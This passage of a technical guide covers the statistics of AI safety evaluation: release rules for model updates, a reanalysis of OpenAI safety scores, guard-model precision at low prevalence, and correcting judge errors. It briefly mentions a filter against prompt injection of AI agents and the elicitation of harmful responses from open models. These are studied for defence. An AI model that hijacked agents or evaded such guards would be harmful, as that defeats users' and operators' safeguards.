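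Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which gaps in a ranking are statistically significant. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, an exam-style test. After correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a real decline in a small safety category much harder to detect. Suppose each of the 50 items in a category has a 10% chance of a negative flip and no chance of a positive one. Without correction, the exact McNemar test would detect this ten-point fall 38% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for eight categories, the test requires nine flips in the same direction instead of six, and would detect the fall only 6% of the time. With 200 items, it would almost always detect the fall even after the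 correction.

A corrected test is appropriate when a developer wants to report that a particular category got worse. It is a poor basis for declaring a model safe, because a stricter correction makes it easier for a bad model to pass.

### "No significant fall" and "shown not to have fallen"

Failing to detect a fall does not show that there was none, because the test may have had too few items. In the 50-item example, the uncorrected test missed a ten-point fall 62% of the time.

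*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares two release rules. The first releases a model unless the data show that its score has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. The second releases it only if the data show that any fall is within that amount. If the true fall is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points, the first rule releases the model with a probability of 55.8% and the second with a probability of 0.083%.

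Statisticians call the second approach a non-inferiority test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the test's margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, fixed before anyone sees the data. A new version passes if the whole 95% interval for its change in score lies above the negative of the margin. The table applies this test with a margin of five points.

| 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant fall? | Conclusion |
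|---|---|---|
| −3 to +2 | No | Any fall is smaller than the margin |
| −4 to −1 | Yes | The score fell, but by less than the margin |
| −12 to +2 | No | The test cannot settle the question |
| −20 to −8 | Yes | The score fell by more than the margin |

The result in the second row, a significant difference that falls within the margin, is common in large tests. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, found a significant difference between the languages for four of 12 models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within its margin of 10.

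The choice of margin can decide the result. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its margin with the one used in CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. CAP-IT allowed a difference of 8 percentage points, and the observed difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9. A margin that suits treatment outcomes may be far too wide for a rare harm. If the old version of a model gives unsafe responses to 2% of prompts, a margin of 8 points would allow the new version to reach 10%.

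A developer who chooses the margin after the test can always find one that the model passes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which audits published claims, guards against this by never treating a margin calculated from a claim's own results as one that was stated in the claim. It also puts equivalence claims that lack the numbers needed to check them in a separate class.

### A release rule for each category

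The following rule applies a non-inferiority test to every category.

1. Before testing, choose a margin and a minimum score for each category. For example, a company might allow two points for self-harm and five for copyright. Set the number of items and runs at the same time.
2. Run both versions on the same items, with the same judge.
3. Calculate the change in each category and its 95% interval.
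4. Release the new version only if every interval lies entirely above minus the margin, and the lower Wilson limit of every new score is above the minimum. Treat the false-alarm rate on safe items in the same way, with a limit on how much it may rise.
5. If a category fails or the result is unclear, keep the old version for that category or delay the release. Collect new items if the existing ones can't settle the question.

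For one run per item, a simple interval that works reasonably well with small counts adds one flip in each direction and two items to the total. With b negative flips and c positive flips, let B = (b + 1) / (n + 2) and C = (c + 1) / (n + 2). The interval for the change is then

C − B ± 1.96 × √((B + C − (B − C)²) / (n + 2))

In the example with eight negative and two positive flips on 50 items, this gives a range from −24.2 to +1.1 points. The fall was not significant under the McNemar test, but the new version fails the release rule by a wide margin. If the items come in related groups, the tester needs a method that accounts for the grouping, such as the one in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026).

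The number of items needed depends on the margin and on how many items change result between versions. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of passing if the new version is truly no worse.

| Share of items that flip | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 160 | 980 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 310 | 2,000 | 7,900 |

Most safety categories have far fewer items than these numbers require, so many developers could not pass such a rule today even with an unchanged model. They could write more items, average several runs to reduce random flips, or accept a wider margin and say so.

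Because the model has to pass in every category, the rule needs no correction for multiple tests. A model that is worse than the margin in some category can pass overall only if it passes that category's test, and the chance of that is at most about 2.5%. But the rule also makes it harder for good models to pass. If an unchanged model had an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent categories, it would pass them all only 17% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take nearly twice as many items per category.

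The rule can also miss a gradual decline when a developer releases versions often. A model that loses two points with each release could pass every time and be ten points worse after five releases. To catch this, the tester should also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

### OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant with earlier models on difficult conversations in eight categories of disallowed content. The score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policy, and an asterisk marks changes from GPT-5.3 Instant that were significant in an exact McNemar test.

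| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points | Significant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 | No |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 | No |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 | No |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 | No |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | Yes |
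| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 | No |
| **Equal-weight average** | 0.901 | 0.857 | −4.4 | Not tested |

Six of the eight scores fell. The failure rate for gore more than doubled, from 13.3% to 29.7%. OpenAI publishes neither a pooled total nor the number of items in each category, and a total could have risen or fallen depending on those numbers. It would have risen if more than about 65% of the items had been nonviolent illicit requests and the rest had been spread evenly over the other categories.

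OpenAI calls the new model "comparable" to the old one in the six categories without an asterisk, meaning that the differences are not statistically significant. It thus treats a failure to detect a fall as evidence that the models perform alike. The score for hate fell by more than the score for sexual content, yet only the fall in sexual content was significant, probably because the hate category had fewer items or more flips in both directions.

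#### What the extremism score can show

The extremism scores suggest that the category has 53 items. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943, which fits three failures (50 / 53), and the earlier GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.981, which fits one (52 / 53). A set of 106 items would fit both scores as well, but GPT-5.5 Instant would then have six failures. GPT-5.3 Instant had none, so all six would be negative flips and the p-value would be 0.031, in which case the score should have had an asterisk. This estimate assumes one response per item, the same items for every model and a 5% threshold.

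With three negative flips and none the other way, the p-value is 0.25. The fall would have been significant only with six failures, or a score of about 0.887. The 95% interval for the change runs from −13.3 to +2.4 points, so the data are compatible both with no fall and with a fall more than twice the one OpenAI observed. Under a five-point margin, the correct conclusion would be that the test was too small.

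#### The other falls

OpenAI does not mention a correction for testing eight categories. Two false alarms in eight tests would be unlikely (about 6% at most), and the gore score fell sharply. The evidence for sexual content is weaker, since a corrected threshold might have removed its asterisk. Six of the eight scores fell, but that adds little by itself, because in eight independent coin tosses, at least six land the same way 29% of the time.

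Small falls between versions can add up. The score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.924 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.908 for GPT-5.2, 0.845 for GPT-5.3 and 0.810 for GPT-5.5. The largest single drop was 6.3 points, but the total was 11.4 points, and the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19.0%. OpenAI's asterisks compare only GPT-5.5 with the version before it, so they can't show whether the longer decline is significant.

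The same card reports that the score for emotional reliance in long simulated conversations fell from 0.995 to 0.963. This means the share of responses that broke policy rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, a change OpenAI describes as not statistically significant. The score counts individual responses, and responses within a conversation are related, so there are fewer independent observations than responses. OpenAI also looked for undesirable responses during online experiments and saw no increase.

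These scores don't show how often ChatGPT gives unsafe responses in normal use. OpenAI built the tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and ran them without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, including one against graphic sexual content. The asterisks are an improvement on OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which described "light regressions" in some of the same categories without reporting a statistical test. If OpenAI also reported the number of items and the flips in each direction, readers could calculate the rest themselves.

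### Regressions hidden by a rising score

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how individual answers change when a company moves from one commercial model to the next. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public questions covering graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction following. They asked each model every question 50 times to estimate how often it answered that question correctly.

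They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the change was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and was at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the procedure produced almost no false positives.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in total, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
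| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

On every test, each upgrade, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, reliably improved results on some questions and reliably worsened them on others. The largest gain in total score was 7.3 points, in mathematics, but results still fell reliably on 6.0% of the questions. Among cases where the total score rose, the largest share of questions with reliable falls was 8.3%, in instruction following.

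Xu and Wu also checked what a tester would have seen with one answer per question. Of the 202 reliable falls they had found across all nine comparisons, only 87 (43%) appeared as negative flips in the single answers. There were 175 negative flips in total, so about half were reliable falls, and eight were on questions where the new model had reliably improved. One negative flip is therefore weak evidence about that item. The McNemar test is still valid for a whole category, because random flips should be equally common in both directions.

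However, repeated runs can't make up for a shortage of questions. The knowledge test had only four questions on military science, with 200 answers from each model. The score fell from 54.5% to 27.0% with GPT-5.5 and then rose to 43.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 200 answers measure performance on those four questions quite precisely, but they give very little evidence about performance on other military science questions.

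The size of the drop also depended on the scoring rule. On instruction following, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below it when the scorer ignored small formatting errors. Those errors are real failures for a company whose software reads the output. When a safety score falls, a tester should similarly check whether the model produced more harmful content or changed its style in a way that affected the judge's scoring.

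Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models gave inconsistent or partly correct answers, so the shares would probably be lower on easier tests. They also studied only one company's models, and none of the tests measured safety. Their results show that the total can change little despite large movements in both directions, but they don't show how often this happens in safety categories.

Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips without testing every category. They studied six updates of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, and compared signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and how differently the two versions rated the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Differences between the versions' ratings helped more often on harder mathematics and programming, but the best signal also varied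 between updates.

The signals were weaker under realistic conditions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 when Sheng and Lu looked only at questions the old model had answered correctly. In real use nobody knows which questions those are, and on the full test the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one of the three cases they highlight, this clearly raised accuracy, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the benefit was largely cancelled because the old model got questions wrong that the new model would have answered correctly. No signal in their study was reliable enough to replace a labelled test of each category.

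## Converting test results into rates in real traffic

A company that runs a guard model needs to know how many messages the model will flag each day, how many of those flags will be wrong and how many unsafe messages it will miss. The company can't read these numbers directly from a test set, because testers add unsafe items until they have enough to measure recall, which makes the share of unsafe messages much higher than in ordinary use. The same problem affects violation rates measured by a judge, because the judge's errors may outnumber the real violations when violations are rare.

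### What carries over from a test

Recall and specificity carry over to real traffic if the unsafe test items resemble the unsafe messages that users send, and the safe items resemble the safe ones. Precision, F1 and accuracy don't carry over even then, because they also depend on prevalence.

Two public datasets show what chatbot traffic can look like. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a random sample of prompts from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. An automated tool set aside the prompts it scored as clearly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. Of the 10,166 prompts, 7.10% were toxic. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations, collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns, and 88.51% of the flagged turns were sexual. HarmBench has no category for sexual content,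 so a guard's recall on HarmBench is weak evidence of its recall on traffic like this.

Scores for the same guard can differ widely between datasets. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its small guard with two others by ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of each class in the data.

| Guard | ToxicChat | XSTest | HarmBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HoloAegis | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
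| ShieldGemma | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

HoloAegis and WildGuard tie on real prompts, but HoloAegis does much worse on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. ShieldGemma does badly on HarmBench partly because its policy doesn't cover several of the harms tested there. Adjusting for prevalence would not predict a model's score on one of these datasets from its score on another.

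False-alarm rates also vary with the kind of message. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical weapons. The classifiers raised the false-alarm rate only slightly on ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, but more noticeably on chemistry questions. A tester should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on a random sample of the product's own traffic wherever possible.

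### From false-alarm rate to precision

Let p be the prevalence of unsafe messages, r the guard's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Correct flags make up r × p of all messages, and wrong flags make up f × (1 − p). Bayes' rule gives precision as the correct flags' share of the total:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a guard with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, for a service that receives a million messages a day.

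| | 50% unsafe | 1% unsafe | 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe messages | 500,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 450,000 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Misses | 50,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 19,800 | 19,980 |
| Total flags | 460,000 | 28,800 | 20,880 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

A developer who tested this guard on a balanced set could accurately report a precision of 98%, but at 0.1% prevalence, moderators would read about 23 flagged messages for each unsafe one they found. Precision falls between the last two columns because there are fewer unsafe messages to catch. The number of false alarms hardly changes, since nearly all the traffic is safe in both.

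The odds form of the rule is easier to use without a calculator. The odds that a flag is correct are r / f times the odds that a message is unsafe. Here r / f is 45, so half the flags are correct when one message in 46 is unsafe. At 0.1% prevalence, a guard with the same recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its flags to be correct.

Even when a classifier has a high ROC-AUC, most of its flags can be false alarms if toxic prompts are rare. Li and colleagues report an AUC of 0.955 for HoloAegis on ToxicChat, with a false-alarm rate of 10.8% at 90% recall. At those rates, 39% of its flags are correct if 7.1% of prompts are toxic, but fewer than 1% are correct if only 0.1% of prompts are toxic.

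The prevalence used in the formula is also uncertain. On the WildChat data, one detector flagged 8.12% of user turns and another flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked manually and found that most turns flagged by a single detector were toxic, which suggests that both detectors miss many toxic turns. The guard in the table would have a precision of 0.64 if only the turns flagged by both detectors were unsafe, and 0.84 if every turn flagged by either one was. The right prevalence also depends on the harm, since toxic content as a whole is far more common than, for example, requests for help with weapons.

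The same arithmetic applies to any outcome whose rate differs between safe and unsafe messages, including referral to a human. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a filter for messages that try to hijack an AI agent. In one configuration, the filter sends 68.5% of the test messages to a reviewer. If referrals count as flags, recall is 94.77% and the false-alarm rate is 11.70%. If they don't, recall is 0.80% and the false-alarm rate is 1.51%.

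The paper argues that so many referrals would rule out most deployments. But these rates imply that about 70% of the test messages were malicious. If 1% of real messages were malicious, reviewers would receive 94% of those and 10% of the harmless ones, or about 11% of all traffic. The objection still holds at 110,000 referrals per million messages, but the published referral rate is six times as high as this estimate.

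### Choosing a cutoff at a fixed false-alarm rate

When nearly all traffic is safe, the false-alarm rate largely determines how many people a guard inconveniences and how many moderators a company needs. Developers therefore often choose that rate first. They run the guard on a large sample of safe messages, set the cutoff so that only the chosen share scores above it, and measure recall on unsafe messages at that cutoff.

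Suppose that raising the cutoff lowers the false-alarm rate of the guard in the table from 2% to 0.1%, and its recall from 0.90 to 0.70. At 0.1% prevalence, the guard would then raise 1,699 flags per million messages, 700 of them correct, and its precision would rise from 0.04 to 0.41. It would miss 200 more unsafe messages and raise 18,981 fewer false alarms, or about 95 fewer for each extra miss. By the expected-cost rule given earlier, the change is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 95 times as bad as a false alarm.

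Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of cutoffs for two classifiers, one reading prompts and one reading responses, and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a test collection while meeting three limits on false alarms. The whole system could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most five points on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Its false-alarm rate on single-turn WildChat prompts could be at most 5%. It makes sense to set a looser limit for deliberately difficult prompts than for ordinary conversations, because difficult prompts are rare in use.

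Measuring a very low false-alarm rate requires a large number of safe items. The table gives the 95% Wilson interval for a guard that wrongly flags exactly 0.1% of those items.

| Safe items | False alarms | 95% interval for the false-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

In a sample of 10,000 messages, ten determine the cutoff, so another sample could give a quite different one. A tester needs about 100,000 messages for a precise estimate.

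People don't have to label all 100,000 messages. When almost all traffic is safe, the tester can estimate the false positive rate by running the guard on a random sample, having people read only the flagged messages, and dividing the number of wrong flags by the sample size. The few unsafe messages in the sample barely change the result.

Recall is harder to estimate because it requires finding the unsafe messages that the guard missed. With the original cutoff and 0.1% prevalence, the guard misses 100 unsafe messages per million. These are scattered among 979,120 unflagged messages, so people would have to read about 98,000 of those to find ten. Reading more of the messages that score just below the cutoff finds some misses sooner, but other misses can score far below it.

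### Reweighting results to the traffic mix

Weighting harm categories by their share of unsafe traffic can greatly change a guard's overall recall. Suppose a guard catches 95% of sexual content and 60% of other unsafe content. On a test set where 10% of the unsafe items are sexual, its recall is 63.5%. If that share were 88.5%, the share the moderation tool measured in WildChat, its recall would be 91.0%.

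Safe traffic needs the same treatment. Suppose one safe message in 1,000 is a technical chemistry question, and a guard wrongly flags 25% of those. These false alarms would add only 0.025 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate, which the company would barely notice, but a chemist would have one in four legitimate technical questions refused.

Reweighting changes which test items most affect the result. Sexual content carries 88.5% of the weight, so if the guard's 95% recall on it came from only 20 items, that category alone would add a margin of error of about 8.5 points to the overall recall. A tester also can't reweight a category that appears in traffic but is missing from the test. The tester needs to add items for that category, or at least report a range, such as the overall recall if the guard caught none of its items and if the guard caught all of them.

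Testers can also label traffic efficiently by sampling a small group heavily and then giving each of its items less weight. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) uses this method to study the security rules that developers write in plain language for an AI coding agent. A classifier estimated that 16.6% of the rules had a matching built-in control. The classifier had sorted the text into three groups, and annotators checked 60 passages from each. Each labelled passage stood for 63.18, 12.10 or 2.40 passages, depending on its group. The weighted labels gave an estimate of 4.4% for the true share of rules with a matching control.

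When weights are large, a single label can change a result substantially. The annotators found no rule with a control that the classifier had missed, so its recall was 1.000. But the published weights and precision imply that the whole collection contains only about 50 such rules. If the annotators had found one missed rule among the 60 passages from the largest group, it would have counted as 63, more than doubling the total and lowering recall to 0.44. An estimate of recall in traffic has the same weakness, because each unflagged message that people read represents a very large number of others.

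### Published rates from deployed classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for classifiers on its own traffic. The first system in the table is a prototype that Sharma and colleagues built to be hard to defeat, with little regard for false alarms, and the next two are their later versions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining four in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

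| System | Measured on | Published rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Prototype | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% refused |
| Improved version, same policy | Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% false alarms |
| Chemical-weapons version | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Earlier design, retested in 2026 | Production traffic | 0.073% refused |
| One classifier reading prompt and response together | Production traffic | 0.038% refused |
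| Two-stage system | Production traffic | 0.036% refused |
| Final two-stage system | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.050% refused |

In the final system, a classifier that uses very little computing power scores every exchange from the model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The system then combines both scores and refuses 0.05% of all traffic. In a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If the first stage catches nearly every unsafe exchange, unsafe exchanges are about 18 times as common among the escalated ones as in the whole traffic, so the second classifier works at a much more favourable prevalence. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

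The table also provides a rare check on how well a cutoff transfers to production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the cutoffs of the fourth and fifth systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. WildChat was therefore a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude, but one system's refusal rate in production was nearly twice the other's.

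Refusal rates are harder to compare between the two publications. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations over an unguarded model (19 out of 5,000), which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes as not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of queries refused. When Cunningham and colleagues retested the earlier design with a stricter cutoff, it refused 0.073% of queries, which reduces the drop to 32%. Much of the 87% therefore probably comes from the cutoff and the way of counting. The new design's clearer advantages are that it takes far less compute to run and that paid testers found serious weaknesses less often (0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019).

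A refusal rate is also different from a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's summary says that the system refused 0.05% of "harmless queries", but the paper defines the figure as the share of all queries refused. Because so little traffic is unsafe, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05% under either definition. But the refusal rate doesn't show precision, the share of refusals that were correct. Precision can't exceed the prevalence of unsafe queries divided by the refusal rate, so if one query in 10,000 were unsafe, at most 20% of refusals would be correct. Anthropic doesn't publish the prevalence or the system's recall on real misuse.

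### Correcting a violation rate for judge errors

Guards make errors on live traffic, and judges make them on test results. As shown earlier, a judge with recall r and false-alarm rate f turns a true violation rate x into a measured rate of f + (r − f) × x. Solving for x gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

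The denominator is Youden's J. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to language-model judges and add a confidence interval. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

(m(1 − m) / n + (1 − x)² × f(1 − f) / s + x² × r(1 − r) / u) / J²

where m is the measured rate, n the number of responses the judge labelled, s the number of safe items in the gold set and u the number of unsafe ones. The first term is the usual sampling error, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the judge.

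Suppose a judge flags 240 of a model's 2,000 responses, or 12%. On a gold set, it flagged 160 of 200 violations and 20 of 400 safe responses, so r is 0.80 and f is 0.05. The corrected violation rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 9.3%. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval runs from 5.8% to 12.5%. Without any correction for the judge's errors, the interval would run from 10.6% to 13.5%, which is much narrower and excludes the corrected rate.

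Most of the uncertainty here comes from the 400 safe items in the gold set. Judging an unlimited number of responses would only narrow the margin from about 3.3 points to 2.7, and doubling the number of safe gold items would help almost as much. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between the classes. In this example, the rule gives about 3.7 safe items per violation, so a balanced gold set would waste labels.

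The correction still works if violations are more common in the gold set than in the test, because r and f are each measured within one class. Several alternatives do not have this advantage. Prediction-powered inference, for example, adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the gold set to the judge's result. Lee and colleagues show that this method becomes biased when the gold set and the test have different violation rates.

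### When violations are rarer than false alarms

Now suppose the model's true violation rate is 1%. The same judge would flag about 5.75% of its responses, and most of those flags would be wrong. The corrected estimate would average 1.0%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. If, by chance, the judge flags only 4% of a sample, the formula gives an estimate of −1.3%.

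When correcting for false alarms gives a negative rate, the usual practice is to report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it estimates how often two reviews of a scientific paper make the same point. Its judge has a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so any measured rate below 3.2% becomes zero. But the 3.2% comes from three errors on 94 pairs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The paper properly accounts for this uncertainty in its intervals by resampling the judge's error rates along with the data. A reader who saw only the zero might think the judge had shown that the reviews never make the same point.

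When a judge flags nothing, the correction formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, even if the judge missed defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that found no defects in one batch of conversations with a commercial AI agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The paper estimates that a measured defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of between 29% and 56%, because the judge catches only about one defect in five. It calls this an order-of-magnitude illustration because recall was measured on types of defect, while the correction requires recall on single turns in a conversation.

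When violations are rare, using human labels alone may require less labelling than using a judge. To measure a 1% rate to within half a percentage point with the judge above, a tester would need roughly 13,000 safe gold items, even with unlimited judged responses. If people labelled a random sample of the model's responses directly, about 1,500 would be enough.

Lee and colleagues give a condition for when a corrected judge estimates the violation rate more precisely than using the same number of human labels directly on the test. If the judge's recall and specificity are both 95%, the violation rate must be between about 6% and 94%, and if both are 99%, it must be between about 1% and 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, met the condition. Many safety tests have violation rates below 1%, so a corrected judge will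 often estimate them less precisely than human labels alone. It can still be useful for finding violations that people then check.

### Judges whose errors vary by model and harm

The correction assumes that the judge has the same recall and false-alarm rate on the test as on the gold set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this assumption often fails when testers try to make models misbehave. The researchers used five common methods to elicit harmful responses from four open models, with 100 HarmBench prompts. They then compared human labels for 6,642 of the responses with the decisions of four judges, including Llama Guard 3.

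On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. Their accuracy also varied with the elicitation method, the model, the harm category and the individual prompt. On responses to unmodified prompts, for example, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Moving the cutoff wouldn't have helped much. For one judge on Llama's responses, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across methods. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some prompts nearly all of them were wrong.

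However, these results come from a selected sample. To save effort, people labelled only responses that an earlier judge had flagged. Of those, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. (The paper reverses the shares, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless.) The earlier judge had therefore wrongly flagged all the harmless responses, and another judge was more likely to wrongly flag these than the average harmless response. The study shows that judges do badly on difficult responses and that the difficulty varies, but it can't show a judge's false-alarm rate on all responses or provide information about violations that the first judge missed.

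The researchers correct a model's measured violation rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. With a precision of 22%, a measured rate of 50% would become 11%. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for violations the judge misses, which would require also dividing by recall. Precision also depends on how common violations are, so the precision measured for one model or method shouldn't be used for another.

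*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of applying the same correction to two models when the judge grades less accurately for one than the other. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which have known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J of 0.09), and did better on Qwen's (J of 0.38).

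| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge results | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying a single correction to both models made a wrong estimate worse, because dividing by J also magnifies any difference in the judge's error rates between the two models. Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++, a refined form of prediction-powered inference, relies mainly on the human labels when the judge is poor. Its estimate had the right sign, but its interval excludes the true difference.

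Correcting two models' safety scores with the judge's error rates on only one of them can widen a false difference between the models. Suppose both models have a true violation rate of 5%, and a judge has a recall of 0.80 on each but a false-alarm rate of 5% on the first and 8% on the second. The measured rates are 8.75% and 11.6%. If the tester corrects both with the error rates from the first model, the results are 5.0% and 8.8%. The gap grows from 2.9 points to 3.8, even though the true rates are equal.

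Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. When two models are close, this check isn't enough to justify using a single correction for both. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the single correction still gave a gap of 8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3.

A judge whose errors vary by harm category causes a similar problem within one model. A correction based on a pooled gold set is right only if the test has the same mix of categories as the gold set, among both safe and unsafe responses. Otherwise the tester has to correct each category separately and then weight the results by each category's share of traffic. For two models and eight categories, that means 16 sets of human labels, each with enough safe responses to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely. Few testers can collect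 that many labels. If human labels are scarce and violations are rare, it is usually better to label a random sample of responses from the model under test, because the resulting estimate doesn't depend on the judge.

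## Writing up the results

After measuring a guard model and estimating how it will behave in real traffic, a tester has to decide which numbers to report. When one class dominates the test data, a few selected figures can all be accurate and still make a guard that has stopped catching self-harm look like an improvement. If testers report their results in a fixed order, they have less room to pick, and readers can more easily see what is missing.

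### The order of a report

1. The decision that the results should inform. A guard that sorts messages for human review can raise more false alarms than one that suspends accounts, so readers can't judge a score without knowing its use.
2. The number of items by class, harm category and source. Readers need these counts to see which groups dominate the total, and whether a classifier could do well by recognising where an item came from.
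3. Trivial baselines on the same items. An accuracy of 95% means little if a program that always answers "safe" gets 94%.
4. Recall and specificity, each with a 95% interval. Together they expose a guard that flags nearly everything or nearly nothing, which accuracy can hide.
5. A table of harm categories, with counts. Five items out of six and 500 out of 600 give the same percentage but very different evidence.
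6. The headline number, with its formula and weights. The averaging rule can decide which model comes first.
7. Changes from the previous version, item by item and in both directions. Readers can't test whether a fall is more than chance if they have only the two scores.
8. The prevalence behind any claim about real use. Precision depends on it, so readers can't check such a claim without it.
9. The quality of the judge or of the human labels. When violations are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber them.
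10. Results for individual items, where the tester can release them. Readers can then recalculate every figure above with weights of their own.

The tester should settle the decision, the headline formula and any minimum scores before running the models, and the report should confirm this.

### One result, reported badly and well

Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace version 1 of its guard with version 2. It tests both on the same 2,000 messages, 90% of them safe. A poor report might read:

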